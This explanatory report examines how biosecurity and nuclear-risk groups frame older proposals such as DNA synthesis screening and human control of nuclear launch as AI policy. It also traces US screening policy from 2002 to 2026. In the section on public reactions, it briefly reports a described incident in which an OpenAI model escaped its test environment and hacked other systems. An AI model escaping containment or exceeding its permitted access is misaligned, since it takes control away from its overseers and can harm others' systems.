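# Presenting biosecurity and nuclear work as AI work to win funding and political attention

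## What it means to present biosecurity and nuclear work as AI work

Biosecurity is work to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks of dangerous disease, whether deliberate, accidental or natural. Nuclear risk reduction is work to keep states from using nuclear weapons, on purpose or by mistake. Both fields are decades older than today's artificial intelligence (AI), and both have proposals that legislators and donors have heard many times. In recent years, organisations in both fields have increasingly presented those proposals as responses to AI.

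AI framing means presenting a problem or proposal that predates current AI as a matter of AI risk or AI policy. The framing may or may not be sincere. AI may well have made an old proposal more urgent, and an organisation that believes so has good reason to mention it. In biosecurity, the AI argument mainly concerns deliberate misuse, and specialists use the label "AIxBio" for the risks and tools that arise where AI and the life sciences meet.

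### Two proposals, each described twice

Commercial firms make DNA and RNA to order from genetic sequences that customers send online, and deliver the material by post. Synthesis screening means checking the orders and the customers before delivery. In its guidance, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) advises suppliers to follow up any concern about the sequence or the buyer, and to contact the government if the concern remains.

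Arguments for screening gene orders have not always relied on AI. United Press International's *Your bioweapon is in the mail* (2005) relayed an investigation by the magazine New Scientist into whether terrorists could buy genes for bioweapon agents by mail order. The magazine asked 16 firms whether they screened for such sequences. Of the 12 that replied, five screened every order, four screened some and three screened none. HHS based its concern on the advance of synthesis technology and the open availability of pathogen genomes.

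By 2024, officials were linking synthesis screening to AI. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) issued its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) under President Biden's executive order on AI, and officials wrote in the announcement that it "helps manage the risks of AI". In a June letter to OSTP's director, Senator Jon Ossoff (2026) counted "the synthesis and trade of nucleic acids" among the biosafety risks associated with AI. The same month, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined scientists and DNA manufacturers in signing *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), an open letter that the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, helped to organise. The signatories used AI to explain the urgency but based their case for screening on older arguments, writing that the issue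 "is not new" and that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI".

Launch control has gone through a similar change. Leaders receive warnings and order or withhold nuclear use through nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems. The older fear about these systems is an accident. In a paper for the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment traces some of the most dangerous moments of the nuclear age, including the Cuban Missile Crisis, to misperception, poor communication and organisational failings. One remedy for machine error is to keep people in charge of each step, and the Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review already promised a human "in the loop" for every action critical to a presidential decision on nuclear use.

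Senator Ed Markey and three colleagues quoted that promise in the findings of the U.S. Senate's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023*. The bill would bar federal spending on any autonomous system that launches a nuclear weapon, or selects targets for a launch, without meaningful human control. Markey argued, Common Dreams reported, that humans should hold this power and "not robots". John Tierney, director of the Council for a Livable World, an arms control group, praised the bill for reducing the risk of a weapon "being launched by mistake" through AI, and then described it as codifying existing Defense Department policy. Putting that policy into statute would prevent a later administration from rewriting it alone, a benefit that doesn't depend on presenting the bill as an AI measure.

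### Risks that AI creates, worsens or leaves as they were

Whether it is fair to describe biosecurity or nuclear work as AI work depends on how AI changes the underlying danger. *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, is a useful guide. It came out of a June 2025 roundtable of more than 50 experts, which the federation held with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI and paid for the work. A paper for the participants by Hamza Chaudhry, the institute's lead on AI and national security, covered the older biological dangers first, then how AI alters them, then the concerns that arise only where the two fields meet.

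Many biological dangers would remain even if AI progress stopped tomorrow. Chaudhry's examples include the 2017 reconstruction of horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA for about $100,000. He also lists experiments that make pathogens more transmissible or virulent, the growing number of high-containment laboratories, and the publicly available genomes of Ebola and the 1918 influenza. In a companion paper, Oliver Stephenson of FAS adds the price of synthetic DNA, which fell from around $10 per base pair (one "letter" of the genetic code) in 2000 to under 10 cents, though the decline has largely levelled off.

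AI worsens a danger when it removes an obstacle that had held people back. According to Chaudhry, most bioterrorism attempts by non-state groups failed because acquiring, growing and weaponising a pathogen is hard. A language model that explains a protocol and works out why an experiment failed could make this easier. The measure of this effect is uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI model than with other available resources such as the internet. A model that only repeats what a search engine would have found gives no uplift, even if its answer looks alarming.

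Early tests found little evidence that language models would help attackers. In an exercise in 2023 and 2024, the research organisation RAND found no statistically significant difference between attack plans that people made with language models and plans they made with the internet alone. OpenAI found at most a "mild uplift" from GPT-4. Those models are several generations old. Anthropic switched on extra protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, citing the model's growing knowledge of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The signatories of the 2026 open letter wrote that AI systems outperform PhD-level virologists on questions about laboratory procedures in their own specialities, but also called the evidence on present-day threats "genuinely mixed". The threat is hard to assess partly because research lags behind the models. One participant at the FAS roundtable pointed out that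 the research shaping policy in 2025 had appeared in 2024 and used models from 2022.

AI creates fewer dangers than it worsens. The best candidate for a danger it creates is a design tool that produces a harmful sequence unlike that of any known pathogen, so that a supplier who compares orders with a list of known threats would miss it. Chaudhry's other examples are less clear-cut. Large public collections of pathogen genomes do become a new kind of hazard once someone can train a model on them. But he also counts confusion over which government agency is responsible, a problem biosecurity had long before AI. The line between creating a danger and worsening one is blurry, which makes it easy to present an old problem as an AI problem.

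The nuclear field needs the same sorting. FAS participants identified eight ways to use AI in nuclear systems: weapons research, monitoring, decision support, planning, communications, maintenance, force management and the direction of forces. They thought research was comparatively safe but decision support could be extremely risky. The arsenals and the expiry of the New START treaty between the United States and Russia are dangers with or without AI. Software that speeds up warning and advice could worsen an existing danger because, as one panellist argued, delay gives diplomats time to calm a crisis. Handing launch authority to an AI system would create a new danger. FAS therefore warned against discussing "AI and nuclear", which can cover both predictive maintenance and nuclear war, as a single policy problem.

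### New work, old work that matters more, and relabelling

Some of what biosecurity groups now do is new work on a real AI problem. Examples include measuring uplift and screening sequences by what they would do rather than by what they resemble. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's AIxBio Global Forum has working groups on biological design tools and on risk evaluation, which would have had little to discuss a decade ago.

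Synthesis screening is mostly old work that AI has made more important. A biological attack takes both knowledge and material. AI may be eroding the knowledge barrier, but its output is only information until somebody makes the molecule; the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) makes the same point about AI-generated designs. Controls at the point where a digital sequence becomes physical material therefore matter more, which is why Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describe synthesis as the key chokepoint. However, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports the view of some biosecurity professionals that ordering short fragments is only the start of a complicated process, and that there are many other ways to obtain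 a pathogen. How much AI raises the value of screening therefore depends on how many attackers would go through a DNA supplier.

Relabelling is AI framing that changes how work is described but not the work itself. Clear cases are hard to establish. The weaknesses NTI recorded at a Capitol Hill discussion titled "Biosecurity and Innovation in the Age of AI" included fragmented federal oversight and voluntary DNA screening, both long-standing complaints. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *AIxBio* page lists a paper on the general state of US genomic surveillance among its AI publications. Either example could be relabelling, but it could equally be a sensible way to classify work that has some bearing on AI.

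One rough test is whether anyone's duties would change if every mention of AI were deleted. On November 5, 2026 the White House issued a national screening policy, and NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out its terms. Recipients of federal life-science money must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, who must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA), verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. Those duties would stay the same after the deletion. In 2006 a federal advisory board had already recommended common screening standards, customer checks, record keeping and a link to federal funding. But NTI also wants Congress to authorise tests of screening software against AI-designed sequences, and that request would disappear, so one proposal can contain both old and new work.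 The test doesn't settle whether AI has made the old work more valuable, because that depends on the threat rather than the proposal's wording.

### Why the two fields look for a new frame

Salience is how prominent an issue is for the public, funders or legislators at a given time. The salience of biosecurity rises with an outbreak and falls afterwards. Mehta and Hopkins list the coronavirus pandemic among the reasons screening gained attention, but the pandemic has also become awkward to invoke. In the third roundtable paper, Yong-Bee Lim of FAS describes a field under heavy scrutiny and a public polarised by arguments over COVID-19 and risky research. AI has fresh attention and less of that history, and people already know stories about it. Lim borrows four from an earlier study of AI rhetoric: an arms race, killer robots, a world without work and an economic gold rush. Markey's line about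 robots fits the killer robot story without any explanation of how NC3 works.

Nuclear groups have a plainer reason to present their work as AI work, since philanthropy for their field has shrunk. AI money can support experts in other fields. For example, the Future of Life Institute paid for the FAS roundtables on both biology and nuclear weapons as part of a project called "AI x Global Risk Nexus". Lim's paper also contains a warning for these experts. He links technological hype to "feast-and-famine cycles" and calls for steady effort in areas such as disease surveillance, whatever technology is popular.

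### What counts as evidence

Organisations rarely record why they chose a title. A group may add "AI" to a programme because it has changed its mind about the threat or because it has noticed that AI work attracts grants, and its staff would most likely give different reasons. Readers cannot tell these motives apart from public documents, but they can find out what changed and when.

A grant call shows what a funder asked for, and an applicant who starts writing about AI after the call has responded to it, whatever the applicant believes. Bill texts show what a proposal would require and are safer evidence than the coverage of them. The 2026 open letter described "a real possibility" that knowledge barriers would erode. *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), a Fortune article, had a headline saying that AI "is making it too easy"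 to create bioweapons. A reader who relied on the headline would attribute to the signatories a claim they had avoided.

Names and dates are useful evidence, but it is easy to read too much into them. *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology* (Pannu, 2025) is testimony from a House hearing on biosecurity whose title mentioned AI. NTI first convened its AI forum in 2024. The earliest work on the Johns Hopkins page is testimony from November 8, 2023, nine days after Biden's executive order on AI. The field may have followed the politics, but the timing fits equally well with both having responded to the same advances in AI.

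Mehta and Hopkins found three federal actions on screening between 2006 and 2018 and 18 since 2022, but AI may not explain the whole increase. Three of the 18 date from September and October 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, and only one of those, a letter from Representative Anna Eshoo, has AI in its title. Four of the 18 titles mention AI, but none of the five bills' titles does. Titles are a crude measure, since the 2024 framework doesn't have AI in its name but its announcement cites the AI order. The early count may also be too low, because the table omits a federal working group on screening, convened in 2007, that Epstein and colleagues describe.

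The best way to judge whether the AI label helped is to compare labelled proposals with similar ones that lacked it. If the unlabelled proposals advanced at the same pace, the label probably did little. For example, President Trump's May 2025 order on biological research called for stronger screening under a title that did not mention AI, and the November 2026 policy followed from it. Organisations' own accounts of who deserves credit should also be checked against the record. In a survey of AI and biology, NTI presented the Senate's 2026 screening bill as building on "years of advocacy" by itself and its partners, an explanation that does not involve AI.

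## How linking an issue to a more prominent one can win support

Advocates were attaching old proposals to newly prominent issues long before AI became one, and political scientists and sociologists have studied how they do it. A prominent issue draws scarce attention, and advocates attach a proposal they already have to it. People and committees that had ignored the proposal then take it up, and some become new allies. Researchers have tested the early steps of this process more thoroughly than the later ones, so there is stronger evidence that linking gets a proposal considered than that it wins votes.

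### From borrowed attention to new allies

Legislators, officials and donors can deal with only a few problems at once. Nuclear weapons have lost much of their share of that attention, and NTI's *Rewriting the Narrative on Nuclear Weapons* describes this decline as happening while the threats were growing. A group in this position can try to make its own issue prominent again, but joining a debate that is already under way is usually quicker. NTI's *The Critical Mass Project* tries to revive interest by recruiting actors, directors and writers to call attention to nuclear dangers. Its page also features a poll about AI, in which 85% of registered voters supported working with China to reduce AI risks.

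The best-known account of how a proposal gets onto the agenda is *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), by the American political scientist John Kingdon. It draws on 247 interviews with people involved in federal health and transport policy. Kingdon described three "streams" that run largely independently. In the problem stream, people come to see some condition as something government should fix, often after a disaster or a worrying statistic. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals over many years, and those that survive tend to be technically feasible and acceptable to other specialists. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of administration, the national mood and pressure from organised interests. A policy window opens when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide. It usually closes soon afterwards, so advocates need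 to have the proposal ready in advance.

Many solutions are therefore older than the problems they are supposed to solve. One of Kingdon's examples was urban mass transit, which its supporters presented first as an answer to traffic congestion, then to air pollution, and then to the energy shortages of the 1970s. If policy is normally made this way, reusing an old proposal such as DNA screening is not a sign of bad faith, though the proposal may still not suit the new problem.

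A prominent issue may also lack proposals of its own. *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, Schiff's study of how the United States set its AI policy agenda, found that broad statements about ethics often failed to produce specific solutions. Schiff suggests that the available solutions may not have been feasible or acceptable enough, and that agencies faced institutional constraints. Advocates who already have a detailed rule to propose have an advantage in these conditions.

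Kingdon's framework is mostly about timing. Sociologists of social movements have studied more closely why a new audience would accept a connection between two issues. Snow, Rochford and colleagues (1986), in *Frame Alignment Processes, Micromobilization, and Movement Participation*, identified four ways a movement aligns its message with potential supporters' beliefs. Frame bridging connects compatible concerns that nobody had yet linked. Frame extension widens the message to include issues that potential supporters care about but were incidental to the original cause. A movement can also amplify a value its audience already holds, or try to replace the audience's understanding of the problem.

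AI framing can be bridging or extension. A biosecurity group that explains DNA synthesis to donors worried about AI-assisted pandemics is bridging, because both sides already fear the same event. An arms control group that adds AI to its programme mainly because its audience finds AI interesting is closer to extension. Its new supporters may care more about AI than the original cause, so they are probably easier to lose. Snow and his co-authors developed these categories from fieldwork on religious, peace and neighbourhood movements. The categories describe what movements do but can't be used to predict which link will succeed. More than a decade later, Benford (1997), one of the co-authors, was still calling for systematic empirical studies of framing.

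Describing a proposal differently can also change who handles it. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, use "subsystem shopping" to mean choosing the policy field in which a proposal has the best chance. The older term "venue shopping" means choosing an institution, such as one committee over another. Each policy field has its own interest groups, usual solutions and party loyalties. The study draws on a survey of 129 state legislators and on debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Between 2019 and 2022, AI was not yet firmly tied to any policy field, so advocates could steer it towards less partisan ones and win votes from both parties. This became harder as AI was linked to issues already associated with one party.

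This would help explain why biosecurity groups might prefer a technology or national security committee to a health committee that is still arguing about COVID-19. However, only about 2% of the legislators approached answered the survey, and the case studies covered only measures that became law, so they leave out advocates who sought a more favorable committee and failed.

Committee membership seems to affect who takes notice. Penn State's *Advancing the relevance of research to policymakers during times of crisis* summarises four randomised trials in which researchers emailed state legislators, state staff and federal staff fact sheets on subjects including COVID-19, police violence and domestic violence. Choosing recipients by committee assignment and personalising the subject line were the two changes that most often raised engagement. How common the problem was in the recipient's state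 mostly made no difference. The trials did not test whether describing the same problem differently would interest a different committee.

New allies are the easiest result to observe. According to FAI, signatories of the 2026 open letter on DNA screening included the head of Microsoft AI, Nobel laureates and a bipartisan group of national security experts. AI executives would have had little reason to sign a letter about DNA suppliers if nobody had connected DNA screening to AI.

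### Joining the climate agenda

Climate change offered international organisations a similar opportunity. *Climate Change Bandwagoning* (Jinnah 2011) examines the strategic links that formed as climate politics moved to the centre of international relations. An organisation that bandwagons expands its mission to include climate goals, hoping to advance its existing goals too. The attraction was obvious by the summer of 2009, when climate featured in talks between the United States and China, a week-long UN summit and G8 meetings (Jinnah 2011).

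The practice spread widely. Natural Justice's *New Issue of Global Environmental Politics* describes a collection that Jinnah edited with Miquel Muñoz, which covers biodiversity, desertification, fisheries, forests, security and human rights. The article on the UN desertification convention is titled "Combating Ineffectiveness", which suggests why a weak organisation might want a stronger partner. Some of these links had a sound physical basis, since a warming climate does affect forests and drylands. But it is hard to tell from case studies what an organisation would have achieved if it had kept its original mission.

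### Testing AI messages on legislators

The most relevant experiment is reported in Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff's *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023). In late 2021, they worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. They randomly varied whether the email told a story, offered expert information or simply described the organisation. They also varied the frame, with some emails emphasising technological competition and others the ethical implications of AI. The researchers then recorded who clicked on links and who registered for or attended a webinar.

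Compared with the plain description, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%. The difference was too small to show that stories worked better. The competition and ethics frames also performed equally well. The subjects included rivalry between the United States and China and the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, according to Schiff and Schiff's (2024) own account of the work, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*. Legislatures with more staff and resources engaged more, as did those in states that had not yet legislated on AI.

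An advocate could reasonably conclude that a concrete case is worth including in an email. But every message came from an AI organisation and concerned AI policy, so the experiment cannot show whether adding AI to another subject attracts more interest. The percentages are also relative increases in clicks and webinar activity, which take a legislative office very little effort and do not require anyone to support a bill.

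Adam Zelizer's field experiment came closer to real decisions. As he explained in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, he briefed about 75 members of a southern state legislature on pending bills. He randomly picked four of 16 bills for each legislator to see how information changed positions on legislation. He varied whether legislators were briefed on a bill, not how the briefing framed it. A similar experiment could test framing by describing the same DNA screening bill to some legislators as an AI safeguard and to others as protection against bioterrorism.

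### Persuasive wording in grant applications

Funders are harder to study because they rarely release the applications they reject. For *Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science* (2024), Peng, Qiu and colleagues obtained 13,520 proposals, both funded and rejected, to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder in Denmark. They also obtained 3,210 proposals from one university to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and National Science Foundation. In each proposal, they counted words from a list of 139 promotional terms, such as "unique" and "revolutionary".

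In the Danish sample, each extra percentage point of promotional words was associated with about 46% higher odds of funding, after controlling for factors including the applicant's publications, citations and earlier grants. For a proposal with a 17% chance of funding, that would mean a chance of about 23%. A percentage point is a large change, though, since the typical proposal contained only one promotional word in every hundred.

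A follow-up on medical research, *Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success* (Qiu, Peng and colleagues, 2024), found much the same. It analysed 11,535 applications and estimated that one more percentage point of promotional words multiplied the odds of funding by 1.47 at the foundation and 1.51 at the NIH. Before adjustment, promotional words made up 1.02% of funded proposals to the foundation and 0.98% of unfunded ones, a difference of only about two words in a 5,000-word application. The follow-up covered the same two funders over overlapping years, so it is not an independent confirmation.

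Neither study shows that promotional language caused the awards. Applicants with better ideas may write about them more enthusiastically, and Peng and his colleagues found more promotional language in proposals that combined earlier research in unusual ways. They changed wording only in a computer experiment, not in applications awaiting a decision.

The result is also hard to apply to AI framing because the studies measured how applicants praised their work, whereas AI framing changes the subject under which a funder considers it. A term was listed only if a neutral synonym could replace it without changing the information in the sentence. "AI" would fail that test because it identifies the project's subject.

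### Public reactions to AI and weapons

Message tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the public is less interested in AI-enabled weapons than biosecurity and nuclear groups might hope. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages about AI and asked which message in each set was most likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition, and which was least likely. The 18 messages covered six themes. Jobs and children did best, weapons of mass destruction had a modest effect and existential risk came last. The weapons messages appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

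This method ranks messages against one another, so a message with a low score may still have moved people. All the messages concerned AI, so the results don't show whether a warning about biological or nuclear weapons would have done better without mentioning AI. In *Survey reveals chasm between public and expert views of AI*, a commentator on the Effective Altruism Forum thought that the danger of AI-assisted biology had made almost no impression on the public, although experts increasingly took it seriously. If that is right, AI framing helps biosecurity groups more with donors and officials than with voters.

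A real incident may make catastrophe easier to believe. The research firm Engagious recorded how conservative and liberal focus groups reacted as they heard a script (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). In July the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which persuaded liberals fairly well but not conservatives. In August it instead described an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others. Participants who had never heard of the incident were horrified, and catastrophic risks no longer seemed far-fetched.

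Engagious rewrote other parts of the script between rounds, so the incident may not explain the whole improvement, and focus groups cannot measure how common a reaction is. The July groups supported all six proposed regulations whether or not they feared a catastrophe, so an advocate may be able to win support for a rule without convincing people of the worst case.

Larger polls find broad support for controls on AI. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 78% of 1,007 likely voters chose mandatory standards over no regulation. The question mentioned both preventing AI from helping to create bioweapons and keeping AI under human control, so the effect of the bioweapons clause alone is unknown. Support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight questions. The institute presents the eight questions as a test of framing, but they also described different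 policies.

Human control over weapons is popular too. In a survey of 1,976 adults published by ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, 79% said a human should always make the final decision to use lethal force, including 81% of Democrats and 81% of Republicans. A sponsor of a bill on nuclear launch could cite this as evidence of public support, but the survey does not show that mentioning AI increased that support.

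### Nuclear weapons as a humanitarian problem

The movement that produced the 2017 nuclear ban treaty shows how much support a new framing can win for an old cause. Governments had long discussed nuclear weapons mainly as a matter of security and deterrence, in forums where the nuclear powers could block proposals they disliked. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which works by consensus, had not negotiated a treaty since 1996.

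In April 2010 Jakob Kellenberger, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, urged diplomats to consider first what nuclear weapons do to people. He warned that relief agencies could not adequately help the victims of a nuclear attack. A month later the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, including its five nuclear powers, expressed "deep concern" about the catastrophic humanitarian consequences of any use of nuclear weapons.

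Campaigners already had a proposal that suited this frame: a ban on nuclear weapons that didn't wait for the largest military powers. Humanitarian groups and sympathetic governments had secured bans on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 this way, and the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), founded in 2007, wanted to follow their example. Sixteen states signed a joint statement on the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons in 2012, and by 2015 a similar statement had 159 supporters.

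Norway, Mexico and Austria held conferences in 2013 and 2014 at which doctors, scientists and relief workers described the effects of nuclear explosions. The conferences gave humanitarian specialists a central part in a debate that strategists had dominated. The five recognised nuclear powers stayed away from the first two, though the United States and Britain attended the third.

Supporters then took the proposal to the UN General Assembly, where a majority could approve negotiations over the nuclear powers' objections. The Assembly approved them in December 2016, by 113 votes to 35. On July 7, 2017, 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, with only the Netherlands voting against and Singapore abstaining. The treaty bans the development, testing, possession, use and threatened use of nuclear weapons. ICAN won the Nobel Peace Prize that year, and the treaty took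 effect in January 2021. More than 70 states have joined.

None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part in negotiating the treaty, and none has joined it. On the day of the vote, the United States, Britain and France announced that they did not intend to "sign, ratify or ever become party to it". Most allies that rely on American nuclear protection also stayed out. The treaty binds only states that join it, so it did not require anyone to dismantle warheads.

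The campaign's choice of venue helps to explain both results. Moving to the General Assembly took away the nuclear powers' veto, so the treaty could pass without their consent. The humanitarian argument also did not rebut the case for deterrence. A government can agree that nuclear war would be a catastrophe and still keep its weapons, because it believes that the prospect of catastrophe prevents an attack.

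Supporters reply that stigma works slowly. They point out that some pension funds and banks have dropped companies that make nuclear weapons, and that the landmine ban influenced some governments outside it. The United States, for example, restricted its use of landmines for several years. So far, though, the nuclear-armed states have kept modernising their arsenals, and China has greatly enlarged its own.

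Changing public opinion might eventually put pressure on those governments, but the evidence for this is mixed. World BEYOND War's *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans' Support* summarises research in which vivid information about a nuclear attack made Americans less willing to support one. Support was higher, however, when the decision was the president's rather than the respondents'. *Nuclear Disarmament* reports a smaller survey of 172 people that Faber conducted for the Ikeda Center, a peace organisation. Giving some respondents historical and humanitarian information had almost no effect on their views, though a sample that small could easily miss a modest change.

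The effect of AI framing depends largely on who would have to act. A legislature can require DNA suppliers in its own country to screen orders, so political support can lead directly to an obligation. But only the governments that possess nuclear weapons can change how they launch them, so a hundred states could sign a declaration on AI and nuclear launch without altering anyone's procedures. The nuclear powers would have to give up less than under the ban treaty, since they could keep their arsenals, and the United States had already promised human involvement in 2022. They are therefore more likely to agree, though some of them might be agreeing to what they already do.

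## DNA synthesis screening before and after AI became its main argument

American policy on DNA synthesis screening is the best-documented case of AI framing. The proposal to screen DNA orders is more than twenty years old, and for most of that time its supporters did not mention AI. Officials, companies and legislators left a record at each stage, so readers can compare what it achieved with and without the AI argument.

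### Two decades of voluntary screening

In 2002 Jeronimo Cello, Aniko Paul and Eckard Wimmer, of the State University of New York at Stony Brook, reported that they had made poliovirus from its published sequence and short pieces of commercially available DNA. Virologists had known since 1981 that DNA copied from the polio genome could produce live virus inside a cell. Epstein and colleagues explain that the new result changed the policy debate because the team had not needed any virus to start with. Wimmer told the New York Times that the study was a warning about terrorists.

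George Church, a Harvard geneticist, circulated a plan in 2004 that contained much of today's policy. Suppliers would compare every order with the genomes of "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that the federal government controls. Synthesis machines would need licences. A clearinghouse would investigate matches, look for related orders at other suppliers and alert the authorities to suspicious ones. Church also described how to test and fund the system.

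DNA companies had their own reasons to want rules. In December 2004 Congress made it a crime to synthesise the smallpox virus without permission, punishable by at least 25 years in prison. The law defined the virus so broadly that it arguably covered the related virus used in smallpox vaccine, and suppliers worried that filling an ordinary order could involve them in a serious felony. In June 2006 a Guardian reporter bought a tiny fragment of the smallpox genome using an invented company name and the address of a London house. That summer seven companies formed a consortium to harmonise their precautions and lobby for rules they considered sensible.

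In December 2006, the federal advisory board on biosecurity recommended that the government tie research funding to the use of compliant suppliers. It also warned that regulation would be difficult because scientists could not agree on how to define a dangerous sequence. Federal agencies settled on voluntary guidance, which was easy to update and needed no regulator. HHS published it in October 2010, asking suppliers of double-stranded DNA to detect dangerous stretches as short as 200 base pairs. Neither suppliers nor scientists working on federal grants had to follow it.

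In 2015, Sarah Carter and Robert Friedman of the J. Craig Venter Institute revived the funding idea. They found that most suppliers were following the guidance voluntarily, and argued that requiring federally funded scientists to buy from companies that followed it would give suppliers a strong incentive to comply. The federal government did not adopt such a rule for another eight years.

OSTP began a review of HHS's screening guidance in 2018, the year Canadian scientists published their synthesis of horsepox, but the effort lapsed until HHS revived it in August 2020. The draft of April 2022, released seven months before ChatGPT, already covered RNA, the makers of desktop synthesis machines and orders as short as 50 base pairs. In the final version, published in the Federal Register on October 13, 2023, HHS attributed the wider availability of dangerous agents to a "changing commercial landscape".

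States had also begun to act without citing AI. A Maryland bill of 2021 would have required state-funded buyers to use certified suppliers and fined uncertified suppliers up to $1,000 a day. The Maryland Tech Council objected that screening needed federal regulation rather than a patchwork of state laws, and the bill died before a vote. Using public money as leverage had one modest success before the AI boom, in August 2022, when California required its state university system to write guidance steering purchases towards suppliers with safeguards.

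### Biden's AI order

On October 30, 2023, 17 days after HHS published its guidance, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. One passage directed OSTP to write a screening framework and required agencies that fund life-science research to make using it a condition of their grants. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to develop technical specifications, and the Department of Homeland Security was to devise tests of whether the screening worked.

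Alongside this old proposal, the order required the government to assess how far AI could increase biological risk, according to *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO* by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Science Business' *US launches new controls to guard against AI* quotes an official explanation that presented the funding condition as a way to "manage risks potentially made worse by AI". Officials thus committed to the rule before they had the results of the assessments.

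OSTP released the framework in April 2024 and revised it that September. From April 26, 2025, federally funded researchers were to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and synthesis machines only from suppliers that declared they followed it. Those suppliers had to screen orders, check anyone buying a machine or a sequence of concern, report suspicious purchases and keep records for three years. OSTP had first treated any sequence unique to a controlled pathogen as a concern, but after a scientific objection, the revision counted only those known to contribute to disease or toxicity.

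None of this depended on AI, but the official rationale for screening did. *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*, a guide for suppliers and buyers from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, quotes a description of screening as a measure against "misuse of AI-enabled biotechnologies".

Most of the rule's content predated Order 14110. The advisory board had proposed the funding condition in 2006, and HHS had worked out most of the technical terms by 2022. The AI order added a presidential instruction to the agencies that fund research, which neither the polio experiment nor the horsepox experiment had led to.

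### Trump's order on laboratory research

President Trump withdrew Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. The framework formally remained in place, but Mehta and Hopkins note that the withdrawal put its standing in doubt because the order had created it. The framework was also incomplete. Neither NIST nor Homeland Security had yet produced the specifications and tests that Biden had asked for, so a supplier's own declaration was the only evidence that it complied.

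Nine days after the April 26 start date, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, "Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research". Its main target was gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a pathogen in ways that can make it more transmissible or harmful. According to PolicyRisk's summary, the order gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework and 180 days to produce a strategy for risky research without federal funding, including steps towards screening in that research. Anyone who broke the order's rules could lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for federal life-science grants for up to five years.

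OSTP missed both deadlines. In June 2026 Epstein and colleagues reported that neither document had appeared and that researchers were confused about which rules applied. They describe the framework as rescinded, but the official notice on the HHS preparedness office's page, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, said only that agencies would "revise or replace" it. The 2023 voluntary guidance seemed to be back in effect, but some scientists believed the framework had already cancelled it.

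Supporters of screening saw the danger of relying on executive orders. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group, warned of "policy whiplash between administrations" in its *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) and urged Congress to put the funding requirement into law.

Meanwhile, AI had again become an official reason for screening. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that federally funded institutions use only suppliers that screen, and called for enforcement in place of voluntary declarations. On December 17, 2025, a House hearing examined biosecurity "at the intersection of AI and biology". The administration had dropped Biden's AI order without rejecting the argument that AI made screening more important. By the end of 2025, screening had a legal basis in an order about laboratory research, though public arguments for it still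 drew on AI.

### AI companies and the campaign for a law

On January 29, 2026, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act. Mehta and Hopkins call it the first bipartisan bill to require screening in the private sector. It would apply to every company that sells synthetic DNA, RNA or desktop synthesis machines in the United States, whoever the customer is. The Commerce Department would list dangerous sequences, and suppliers would face audits and test attempts to get past their screening.

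Supporters could argue for the bill without starting with AI. *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, promotes screening as good for an American industry and cites the AI Action Plan as additional support.

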